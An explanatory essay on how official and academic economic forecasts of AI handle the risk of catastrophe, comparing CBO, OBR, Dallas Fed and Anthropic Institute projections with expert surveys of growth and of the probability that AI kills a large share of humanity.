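# How economic forecasts of AI leave out or price catastrophe

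## What it means to leave catastrophe out of a forecast

Economic forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how it will change output, productivity, wages and employment over the coming years or decades. Published figures range from a few tenths of a percentage point of extra annual growth to annual growth of 10 percent or more. Many AI researchers have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large share of humanity or destroys most economic activity. The worst kind, an existential catastrophe, is human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, such as a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Most economic forecasts of AI describe futures without any such catastrophe.

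Economic forecasts of advanced AI are hard to separate from the risk of catastrophe. Economists use the term transformative AI for systems that could change growth or survival at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, usually by automating most human work. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, lay out scenarios for it that range from human extinction, after a takeover by an AI whose goals conflict with human ones, to an abundance that ends scarcity. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, argues that the AI that could raise living standards most also seems most likely to pose an existential risk. If so, leaving out catastrophe makes a forecast of explosive growth less accurate than it makes a forecast of modest growth.

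### Four treatments of catastrophe

Economists who write about AI and growth handle the possibility of catastrophe in one of four ways. They leave it out without saying so, state that they are excluding it, illustrate it with a scenario but give no probability, or assign it both a probability and a price.

When a forecast leaves out catastrophe without saying so, readers can easily miss the omission. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, tabulates published forecasts, starting with a Goldman Sachs estimate from March 2023 of 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year. The table has columns for growth, labor's share of income, employment, computing power and consumer surplus, and Cunningham enters "not discussed" where a forecast skips one of these. No column covers catastrophe. Some of the forecasts may still discuss it, but a reader who takes a growth figure from the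 table cannot tell whether that figure assumes that everyone survives.

Some economists state that their forecasts exclude catastrophe. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the institute of the AI developer Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three paths for the US economy to 2030, with GDP between 1.6 and 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. They assign no probabilities to these paths. They list catastrophic risks first among the forces they omit, which they say "could be important in any of our scenarios". Readers therefore know that the GDP figures exclude catastrophe, but not how much the exclusion matters.

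Wynne and Derr, two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, instead include catastrophe in their chart. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* plots US GDP per person from 1870 and extends it to 2050 along several lines. One continues the historical trend of about 1.9 percent a year, one rises steeply as machines learn to produce everything, and one shows human extinction. Wynne and Derr give no probability for either extreme, but see little empirical evidence for putting much weight on them. They prefer a scenario in which AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. A low weight could mean 5 percent or one in a million, and those probabilities call for very different policies.

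A probability with a price is the only one of the four that can enter a calculation. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) multiplies a 1 percent risk of death by the $10 million that US agencies commonly use to value a life. The result is $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. But explicit numbers may not be well founded. In the 2023 paper, Jones tries annual extinction risks of 1 and 2 percent and calls both "completely made up".

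### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast holds only if some condition is met. "GDP will grow 2.5 percent a year if no catastrophe occurs" is conditional. An unconditional forecast covers every case, each weighted by its probability:

Mean GDP = P(no catastrophe) × GDP without catastrophe + P(catastrophe) × GDP after catastrophe

A forecast that leaves out catastrophe without saying so gives GDP assuming no catastrophe, and lets readers mistake that figure for expected GDP across all outcomes. The mistake is harmless when the omitted outcomes hardly matter to the decision. Including catastrophe can also be a mistake. Someone planning pensions or power stations may want only the figure that assumes no catastrophe, because the plans would have no use in a world without people.

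Forecasters usually state some conditions and leave others open. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, asked for expected US growth, first without conditions and then assuming "rapid" AI progress. The median unconditional forecast was 2.5 percent a year in every group. In principle, an unconditional forecast accounts for the possibility of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey lists existential risk, societal collapse and war among the dangers some economists raised in their written reasoning. Whether these concerns affect the headline number depends on which average the survey reports.

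### Medians, means and a worked example

The median is the outcome with half the probability above it and half below. If a forecaster thinks there is a 2 percent chance of disaster, the median barely depends on how severe the disaster is, because a deep recession and human extinction both fall in the bottom half. The mean adds up all outcomes weighted by probability, so it changes with the severity of the worst ones. A survey that reports its median respondent leaves out the worst outcomes a second time, because a minority who consider extinction likely cannot shift the middle answer much, however strongly they believe it.

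Suppose the economy has a 98 percent chance of growing 2.5 percent a year from 2025 to 2050, and a 2 percent chance of ending in human extinction before 2050. The 2 percent is illustrative and doesn't come from a survey or model. Without extinction, GDP in 2050 is 1.85 times its 2025 level. Median GDP is also 1.85 times the 2025 level, the same as it would be if there were no risk. Mean GDP, counting output after extinction as zero, is 0.98 × 1.85, or 1.82 times the 2025 level. Steady growth of 2.42 percent a year would produce the same mean, so the chance of extinction lowers the growth rate implied by the mean by 0.08 percentage points a year.

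That is less than the usual revisions to a growth forecast. The mean does reflect the small chance of catastrophe, but GDP cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so a 2 percent chance of losing everything lowers mean GDP by only 2 percent. A certain loss of 2 percent of output would lower it by the same amount. Hardly anyone would consider the two equally bad, and economists need a measure of the value of survival to explain why.

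### The value of a statistical life and the utility function

Governments already put a price on deaths, called the value of a statistical life. It is the amount that people or governments will pay to reduce small risks of death, per death avoided. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together, they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The figure is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. It also changes with prices and incomes. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts it at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

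Jones converts the lump sum into a yearly value. If a 40-year-old has 40 years left and a life worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, or roughly six times the annual consumption of about $40,000 per person. Jones's later paper puts 2023 consumption at $56,000, which would lower the ratio to about 4.5. Combining that with the transportation department's value of a life for the same year, $13.2 million, brings the ratio back to almost six.

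To weigh survival against growth, a model also needs to know how much people gain from becoming richer. Most use a utility function with constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption per person, and γ is the risk aversion coefficient, which sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar loses half its value if γ is 1 and three quarters if γ is 2. The constant ū (read "u-bar") sets the value of being alive. Economists normally assign death a utility of zero, and the consumption term is negative when γ is above 1, so without ū life would have a lower utility than death at every income.

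The risk of death a person would accept for higher consumption depends heavily on whether γ equals 1 or exceeds it. Under log utility (γ = 1), every doubling of consumption adds about 0.69 to utility, so utility grows without limit. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25, and so on. These gains never total more than 1, so utility approaches ū but never exceeds it. To match Jones's ratio of six, ū must be 7, which makes life today worth 6 and life with infinite consumption worth 7. A person assured of today's consumption would then refuse a gamble on infinite consumption if it carried more than a one-in-seven chance of death, whereas under log utility the same person would accept any risk short of certain death.

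For the worked example, the last three rows of the table give the guaranteed level of consumption in 2050 that people would value as highly as the actual prospect, which includes a 2 percent chance of extinction.

| Measure for 2050 (2025 = 1.00) | Level | Equivalent steady growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| GDP if no catastrophe occurs | 1.85 | 2.50% |
| Median GDP | 1.85 | 2.50% |
| Mean GDP | 1.82 | 2.42% |
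| Riskless consumption of equal welfare, γ = 1 | 1.62 | 1.96% |
| Riskless consumption of equal welfare, γ = 2 | 1.50 | 1.62% |
| Riskless consumption of equal welfare, γ = 3 | 1.35 | 1.22% |

With γ at 2, a risk that takes 2 percent off mean GDP does as much harm as losing 19 percent of consumption in 2050, because life becomes more valuable as people grow richer. In this calculation, a year of life is worth twelve years of consumption by 2050, up from six. The calculation assumes that population stays constant and consumption keeps pace with GDP. It covers only 2050, so it leaves out all the later years that extinction would remove.

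The price put on life is a weaker point. Economists infer it from people's choices about small risks, and the EPA describes its regulations as changing individual risks by up to 1 in 1,000 a year. A 2 percent chance of extinction is twenty times the top of that range, and it falls on everyone at once. Jones concedes that the models treat a one-in-ten chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person faces the same odds, while many people feel that extinction is worse. If it is worse, the losses in the table are too small.

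### Hazard rates and discounting

"Two percent by 2050" is a total probability, with no information about timing. Growth models therefore use a hazard rate, δ, which is the probability per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If δ is constant, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−δt). A hazard of 1 percent a year for 40 years leaves a survival probability of e^(−0.4), or about 67 percent. In the worked example, δ is about 0.08 percent a year. Mean growth fell by the same 0.08 percentage points because mean GDP grows at the ordinary growth rate minus the hazard rate.

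A probability without a date cannot be converted in this way. The best-known numbers in the debate are estimates of p(doom), a person's subjective probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the columnist Tim Harford (2026) objects that it is unclear what a sensible estimate would look like. He cites the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's requirements that a checkable prediction have an objective measure and a deadline. The deadline matters because a 10 percent probability within a decade implies a hazard of about 1 percent a year, while the same probability within a century implies about 0.1 percent a year.

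The hazard rate also changes how much the future counts. Economists who compare policies over time add up well-being at each date, weighted by a discount factor that usually shrinks as the date recedes. With a constant discount rate ρ the factor is e^(−ρt). If humanity may not survive to enjoy the benefits, the expected value of well-being at date t becomes

e^(−ρt) × e^(−δt) × u(c) = e^(−(ρ+δ)t) × u(c)

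and the hazard simply adds to the discount rate. With a hazard of 1 percent a year, benefits 50 years away lose about 39 percent of their weight. This is why survival risk might also show up in long-term interest rates.

Folding the hazard δ into the discount rate works only if nobody can change the hazard. A higher δ lowers the value of a sea wall, because people are less likely to be around for it to protect. But it can raise the value of a program that makes AI safer, because there is more risk to remove. An analyst who treats δ as a fixed part of the discount rate will capture the first effect but miss the second.

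The formula also contains an ethical assumption. In *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the debate, Greaves notes that the standard framework takes the size of the population as given. Using the same sum to compare populations of different sizes commits the analyst to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being, so that each additional happy life is a gain. This matters for extinction, which is the largest possible change in population. An analyst can avoid the issue by counting only the deaths of people now alive, but this leaves out all future generations.

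### Why GDP is a poor gauge of catastrophe

GDP measures the output of a period, so deaths reduce it only by what the dead would have produced. If machines went on producing after everyone had died, total output might not fall at all. The worked example avoids this absurd result only by setting output to zero.

Output per person is no better as a measure of catastrophe. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* describes the extinction line on the Dallas chart as a collapse to zero. But after extinction, output per person would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the line is a drawing convention. In a catastrophe that leaves survivors, output per person can rise. In the Solow model, the standard model of economic growth, a higher death rate leaves more land and machinery for each survivor. Bell, Devarajan and Gersbach report that when economists applied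 such models to countries with severe AIDS epidemics, they estimated that total growth was 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points a year lower, but that growth of GDP per person was generally higher. In *The Gift of the Dying*, Young (2004) found that because the epidemic in South Africa also lowered fertility, future consumption per person rose even under the most pessimistic assumptions about lost schooling.

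The Black Death is a historical example. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) puts the death toll at about 40 percent of Europe's population. In England, about 55 percent of people died, but estimated output per person fell by only 6 percent from 1348 to 1349, about as much as in a bad recession. Over the next fifty years, output per person rose in England and northern Italy because each survivor had more land and tools. In Spain, which was already short of labor relative to land before the plague, output per person fell steeply until the end of the century. By that measure, Spain suffered the worst disaster of the three, although a smaller share of its people died. A modern catastrophe might not be followed by gains like those in England and Italy, since the plague left buildings, equipment and livestock intact, and a medieval economy depended less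 on specialists.

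## Growth projections from official bodies and AI companies

GDP is a poor measure of catastrophe, but governments have to forecast it because tax revenue and the burden of public debt depend on it. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) does this for the US Congress, and the independent Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) for the United Kingdom. Both expect AI to raise productivity slightly. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and at Anthropic's institute have published much wider ranges, with top growth rates more than three times the fastest of the 1990s dot-com boom.

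### A small boost to productivity

CBO (2026), the ten-year outlook published in February, projects the budget and the economy on the assumption that tax and spending laws stay broadly as they are. The office splits potential growth into growth of the labor force and growth of output per worker, and includes AI in the second. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, puts the boost from AI at 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036. By 2036, output will be 1 percent higher than it would have been without AI, according to Bove (2026), *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*. Slow growth of the labor force holds growth down. In CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), real GDP is projected to grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from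 2027 to 2036.

The boost is small partly because CBO counts the AI tools of 2025. It attributes the gain to generative AI applications "currently in production", in a passage quoted by the news site Quartz, and its forecast reflects economic developments up to December 3, 2025. Warnings of catastrophe concern far more capable systems, which the central projection appears to leave out, along with any benefits they might bring. Bove notes that CBO does list AI's contribution to growth among the main uncertainties in its forecast.

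The administration is more optimistic about growth in general. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) projects growth of 3.0 percent a year over an 11-year budget window, which would leave GDP about 14 percent higher at the end than growth of 1.8 percent a year would. The administration and CBO differ over ordinary growth by far more than CBO expects AI to add.

AI plays a slightly larger part in Britain's forecast. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, projects average GDP growth of about 1.5 percent a year through the 2031–32 financial year. By the end of that period, AI accounts for 0.2 percentage points of the 1.1 percent annual growth in productivity. The OBR set out its reasoning a year earlier in *Forecasting productivity* (2025), which also contains alternative scenarios. According to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy,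 But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025), the OBR thought AI might add as much as 0.8 points within ten years, with most of the effect in the second half of the decade.

The OBR has also looked for signs of AI's effect on productivity in recent data, without a clear result. The share of British businesses using AI doubled in two years, to 30 percent in September 2026. Output per worker in information and communication grew by 7.6 percent a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, up from 1.3 percent before that. But growth also sped up in hotels and restaurants, where AI probably matters less.

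The summary and slides for CBO's outlook neither mention a catastrophe caused by AI nor explicitly exclude one. The OBR lists AI among its key risks, but as something that "could have a significant positive effect" on productivity, with uncertain size and timing.

### What the official ranges cover

Both offices publish ranges around their central forecasts, and a reader might assume that the low end includes disasters. CBO gives a two-thirds chance that real growth in 2026 will be between 0.5 and 3.9 percent. It also gives a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP, which includes inflation, will grow by an average of 2.7 to 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. If the distribution is symmetrical, there is a one-in-six chance that average nominal growth will be below 2.7 percent.

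A range like this can include a chance of human extinction with almost no sign of it, because the range doesn't show how bad the outcomes below its lower end are. If a bell curve has two thirds of its probability between 2.7 and 5.1 percent, moving 2 percent of the total probability to extinction lowers the bottom of that range to about 2.6 percent. Moving 10 percent lowers it to about 2.1 percent, which looks like a forecast of a decade of slow growth.

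CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* also tests the agency's budget projections against four economic scenarios. Each adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to a projected ten-year deficit of $24.4 trillion, an increase of 0.7 to 1.6 percent. Variations of this size are useful to a budget committee, but they are much smaller than those an economic collapse would cause.

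The OBR draws fan charts, in which shaded bands around the central forecast mark outcomes of decreasing likelihood. For 2027, the growth chart implies a one-in-five chance that growth will exceed 2.25 percent and a similar chance that the economy will shrink. The office derives the bands from its past forecast errors, which it assumes are representative of future ones, and does not adjust them for current uncertainty. A danger without precedent therefore cannot affect the bands, which would have the same width whether the true chance of an AI catastrophe were zero or 5 percent.

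The OBR expects future uncertainties to differ from past ones and warns of a "significant risk of unforeseeable adverse shocks" to the economy and public finances. This is the closest either office comes to allowing for catastrophe. The OBR seems to mean shocks like those Britain has suffered since 2008, such as the financial crisis, the pandemic and the jump in energy prices in 2022. It calls its central projection "a conditional forecast" because it takes energy prices and interest rates from financial markets in mid-August, but it does not list the absence of a catastrophe among the conditions.

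### Projections with extreme outcomes

The Dallas Fed chart of June 2025 is unusual among official publications because it shows extinction. Wynne and Derr drew one of its two moderate lines by extending the historical trend, and the other by adding 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade. The second line puts output per person about 3 percent above the trend, a difference of a few thousand dollars in 2050. They took the 0.3 from the low end of a Goldman Sachs range that runs up to 3.0 points, with a median of 1.5.

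The two extreme lines are not based on such arithmetic. Both start from the technological singularity, the idea that AI will surpass human intelligence and set off rapid, unpredictable change. The line shoots upward if the singularity is benign and falls to zero if the machines turn malevolent. Wynne and Derr call both lines "hypothetical". They describe extinction by machines as a recurring theme of science fiction, but add that scientists in the field take it seriously enough to call for guidelines on AI development.

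In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, the political scientist Sean Richey objects that neither extreme line comes from "a model, a regression, or even a spreadsheet". He thinks a central bank should not publish such lines, because doing so lends its authority to speculation. He describes the lines accurately, as the label "hypothetical" more or less indicates. But the missing model is a fault of this chart rather than of the subject, because economists have built growth models that include a chance of extinction.

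Richey's argument is weaker when he treats the 1.9 percent trend as the best guide to an economy with AI. The trend is good evidence about how quickly new technologies raise living standards, but poor evidence about the risk of extinction. Nobody could have compiled 150 years of growth figures in a country where everyone had died, so any such record comes from a country that survived, however large the danger was.

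Korinek and colleagues base their projection on a model, and it is the most detailed of the projections here. They treat the economy as a large collection of tasks that either people or machines can perform. Three numbers determine how much AI raises output: the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of those tasks for which people use it, and the productivity gain when they do. They start from measurements of AI use in mid-2026 and assume different values for 2030.

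| Anthropic Institute scenarios for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those on which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
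| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The extreme scenario comes from multiplying three assumptions, each larger than in the modest scenario. The gain per task, in the model's logarithmic units, is 0.30 in the modest scenario and 0.80 in the extreme one. Multiplying by the share of tasks done with AI gives 0.012 and 0.24. The second figure is 20 times the first, and the extreme GDP gain is also about 20 times the modest one. If growth of 15.4 percent continued, income per person would double every five years, compared with every 35 years over the past century.

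The model also has inputs for what happens to workers, such as the share of AI use that replaces people and the time displaced workers need to find new jobs. In the extreme scenario, nearly 18 percent of cognitive workers (those in management, professional, sales and office jobs) are unemployed, and labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. But no plausible combination of settings produces a catastrophe, because no input lets AI kill people or destroy what they have built. The labor force grows by a third of a percent a year in all three scenarios.

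Korinek and colleagues mention the exclusion in only part of one sentence. They write that the framework "omits many potentially relevant forces, for example, catastrophic risks", and also list political economy, business cycles and disruption in financial markets. The list groups catastrophic risks with very different forces, such as a business cycle, which might take a few percent off GDP for a year or two.

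Charles Jones, one of the five authors, had already multiplied a probability of extinction by the value of a life in his own work, so ignorance of the problem cannot explain why the paper treats it so briefly. The sentence also can't be taken as Anthropic's view of the danger, since the paper states that its authors' views do not necessarily represent those of the company or its institute.

The same caveat covers all three scenarios, but the exclusion matters more in some than in others. By Jones's argument about productive and dangerous AI, it matters most in the extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Judged by mean GDP, it matters most in the modest scenario, where a 1.6 percent chance of extinction would cancel the expected gain, compared with 24 percent in the extreme scenario. But few people would accept a one-in-four chance of extinction in return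 for GDP a third higher.

The paper's survey of 10,980 US adults has the same gap, because it gave respondents no way to express a fear of extinction. It asked when AI will be able to do certain tasks, how widely people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone, and how long displaced workers will take to find new jobs. Fed into the model, the typical answers imply growth of about 5 percent in the year to 2030, which is an estimate of what the public expects AI to do for production and jobs.

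### The forecasters' reasons

Only Wynne and Derr give a direct reason for putting little weight on catastrophe. They cite the lack of empirical evidence. Korinek and colleagues offer the general defense that every model simplifies. CBO and the OBR do not discuss the question in their outlooks, but their mandates and methods suggest possible reasons.

The CBO and the OBR each have a duty to produce a central forecast. In a January preview of its projections, CBO (2026) says it aims for the "middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law". The OBR must by law assess whether the government is likely to meet its fiscal targets. The main target applies to the third year of the forecast, so the office needs one precise path for the budget. A small chance of extinction barely moves the middle of a distribution, so both offices can reasonably leave it out of the headline number.

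The mandate of the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is a weaker excuse for silence about risks. It covers the sustainability of the public finances, and the OBR published separate reports on fiscal risks between 2017 and 2021. In 2022, Parliament gave it more freedom to choose what goes in its annual sustainability report. Yet the table of contents of the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) lists only one item on AI, a box about labor's share of income and tax receipts.

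A short horizon is a better reason to leave out the risk of extinction, at least for some forecasts. The worked example with a 2 percent chance of extinction by 2050 had a hazard rate of about 0.08 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of extinction is 0.4 percent over five years, 0.8 percent over ten and 4 percent over fifty, so a five-year budget forecast loses little by ignoring it.

Forecasters do not include catastrophe in their longer-term projections either. The OBR has a fifty-year baseline scenario in which productivity grows by 1.4 percent a year and Britain's population peaks at just under 73 million in the 2050s. The OBR says its long-term scenarios are illustrations and not forecasts, which would make it easier to include an unlikely disaster among them. CBO projects US federal debt out to 2056, when it reaches 175 percent of GDP, according to AEI.

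The argument from a short horizon also assumes that the danger builds slowly. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because their model does not include rapid progress in robotics, but in their extreme scenario AI transforms the economy before then. If the danger depends on what AI can do, it could rise steeply within those few years.

Data are lacking on the benefits of AI as well as the dangers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve Board economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. They attribute the recent pickup in US productivity to factors that probably predate generative AI. CBO and the OBR still include 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points for AI in their forecasts, respectively, because they are willing to use judgment where they lack data.

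Forecasters can base estimates of productivity gains on workplace trials and the history of earlier technologies. They have less evidence for estimating the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. No earlier technology has done so, and an official figure of 1 percent might have no better basis than the rates that Jones called made up. This is a good argument against publishing a precise probability, but it does not justify treating the probability as zero, which has no data behind it either.

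CBO also cannot say that the effect is too small to count. In the worked example, the 2 percent chance of extinction lowers mean growth by 0.08 percentage points a year, almost as much as the 0.1 points that CBO adds for AI. CBO reports the middle of the range, not the mean, but an analyst forecasting the average outcome could not include the AI boost and leave out a risk of that size as too small.

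Forecasters may also leave out catastrophe to protect their reputations, though none mentions this. The Dallas Fed put extinction on a chart, gave it little weight, and was still accused of having caught the "singularity bug". An office that depends on the trust of politicians from every party has reason to avoid that kind of attention. The simplest remedy is to add a sentence saying that the figures leave out catastrophic risks, as Korinek and colleagues did. This doesn't require estimating a probability, and the OBR already states its assumptions about gas prices in the same way.

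| Source | Horizon | Growth per year | Treatment of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, February 2026 | 2036 | 1.8% on average from 2027 | No mention in the summary or slides |
| OBR, October 2026 | 2031–32 | About 1.5% on average | General warning of adverse shocks that does not mention AI |
| OBR, July 2026 | 2075–76 | About 1.5% in the baseline scenario | Absent from the baseline scenario |
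| Wynne and Derr, June 2025 | 2050 | 1.9% per person, or 0.3 points more for a decade; two hypothetical extremes | One line shows extinction, with no probability |
| Korinek and colleagues, September 2026 | 2030 | 2.4% to 15.4% in the final year | Explicitly omitted |

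## Surveys that ask forecasters about growth and about catastrophe

Official forecasters lack data on the chance of an AI catastrophe, but researchers can ask people for their judgment. In 2026, researchers published surveys that asked about both economic growth and mass death from AI. Respondents expected an economy much like today's, but also gave a small chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity. These answers are compatible because a risk below 10 percent barely changes the usual summary of a growth forecast.

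### The growth survey and its scenarios

Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and their coauthors ran the survey behind *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* from October 2025 to February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 at AI companies and 25 at policy organizations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. The questionnaire took eight hours on average.

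Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can complete about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can complete almost all such jobs that take up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best human minds, finishes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can do housework in any home. A capability counts only if AI can do the work about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

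All three scenarios describe what AI can do, and none describes harm. Rapid progress might end in abundance or in extinction, so respondents had to judge for themselves how likely each was. The growth question did not exclude catastrophe. Respondents were told to enter growth of −100 percent if they thought the question would become invalid, for example because "human economic activity ceases". The survey of US adults by Korinek and colleagues gave respondents no way to enter such an answer.

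For growth, respondents gave a median forecast and a 10th and 90th percentile. A 10th percentile of 1.0 means a one-in-ten chance that growth will be 1.0 percent a year or lower. The table shows the median answer in each group.

| GDP growth per year (10th / 50th / 90th percentile) | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 1.0 / 2.5 / 4.0 | 0.4 / 2.5 / 5.0 | 1.0 / 3.5 / 7.0 |
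| AI experts | 1.2 / 2.5 / 4.4 | 1.2 / 3.0 / 5.3 | 2.3 / 5.3 / 9.3 |
| Superforecasters | 1.0 / 2.5 / 4.0 | 1.0 / 2.5 / 5.0 | 1.0 / 4.0 / 7.0 |
| Public | 1.0 / 2.4 / 3.9 | 1.0 / 3.0 / 5.0 | 2.5 / 4.5 / 7.1 |

If AI progresses rapidly, the median forecast among economists and AI experts together is growth of 4.0 percent a year by the late 2040s, about the US average from 1951 to 1973. Economists expected no faster growth, noting that firms took decades to reorganize around electricity and that an aging population and shortages of power and chips could also hold growth back.

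The researchers also examined why forecasters disagree. Cunningham had argued that they disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Among economists, disagreement about the pace of progress explained only 0.3 percent of the variance in growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to growth explained 16 percent, and individual forecasters' uncertainty explained the rest. The calculation fits a bell curve to each person's three figures, which cannot represent the view of someone who expects either ordinary growth or no economy at all, so the calculation misses disagreement about extinction.

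### How respondents recorded extinction

Some respondents entered −100 percent for growth. One economist saw at least a 10 percent risk of a catastrophic outcome by 2050 and put −100 at the 10th percentile, adding that it might belong at the 15th or 20th as well. This economist's best case was growth of 20 percent a year. A superforecaster saw a 40 percent chance of extinction if developers build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work), and a better than even chance that they will do so by 2050. Together, these imply a risk of extinction above 20 percent, so −100 was also the right entry for this forecaster's 10th percentile.

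Another economist feared that humanity could lose control of AI and that most of civilization could be destroyed, but wrote that this would reduce growth to zero. Zero growth means that output stays flat, whereas an economy that loses most of its output shrinks steeply. The same economist considered major global shocks unlikely before 2030 and wrote that they "therefore exclude them from the forecast", which made an unconditional forecast conditional on no such shocks. The researchers published these comments as examples of good reasoning, so the comments do not show how common each approach was.

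The headline figures are medians of the economists' 10th percentile forecasts, so they show little about the most pessimistic answers. About three quarters of the economists put their 10th percentile for growth in the late 2040s at −0.5 percent or higher. The remaining quarter could have given any lower number without changing the median.

Averaging growth rates would have the opposite fault. If there is a 98 percent chance of 2.5 percent growth and a 2 percent chance of −100 percent growth, the average rate is 0.45 percent, but the same risk lowers average GDP by only 2 percent, as in the earlier worked example.

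### Direct questions about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. The panel answered this wave between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The wave defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by its end, which would be over 800 million people today. The median expert put the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

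The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert attributes about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow.

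Forecasters also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70 percent, the median expert at 62 percent and the median member of the public at 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

In September, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. Its headline figure is the median forecast of four models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the chance of AI killing at least 10 percent of humanity was 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. Individual forecasts for 2050 ranged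 from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra). Harford gives the dashboard's 2050 figure as less than 5 percent. AIRO updates regularly, so the forecast may have fallen after the launch.

Several well-known estimates come from people who build AI or used to. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called a p(doom) of 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute cites an estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25 percent chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

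| Forecaster | Event | Probability | Implied hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, median expert | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% by 2050 | 0.08% |
| AIRO, median of four AI models | AI kills at least 10% of people | 6% by 2050 | 0.25% |
| Amodei | Human extinction | 25% within a few decades | About 1%, if that means 30 years |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Over 10% within a decade | Over 1% |
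| Hinton | p(doom), undefined | 10% "not unreasonable", no date | Cannot be calculated |

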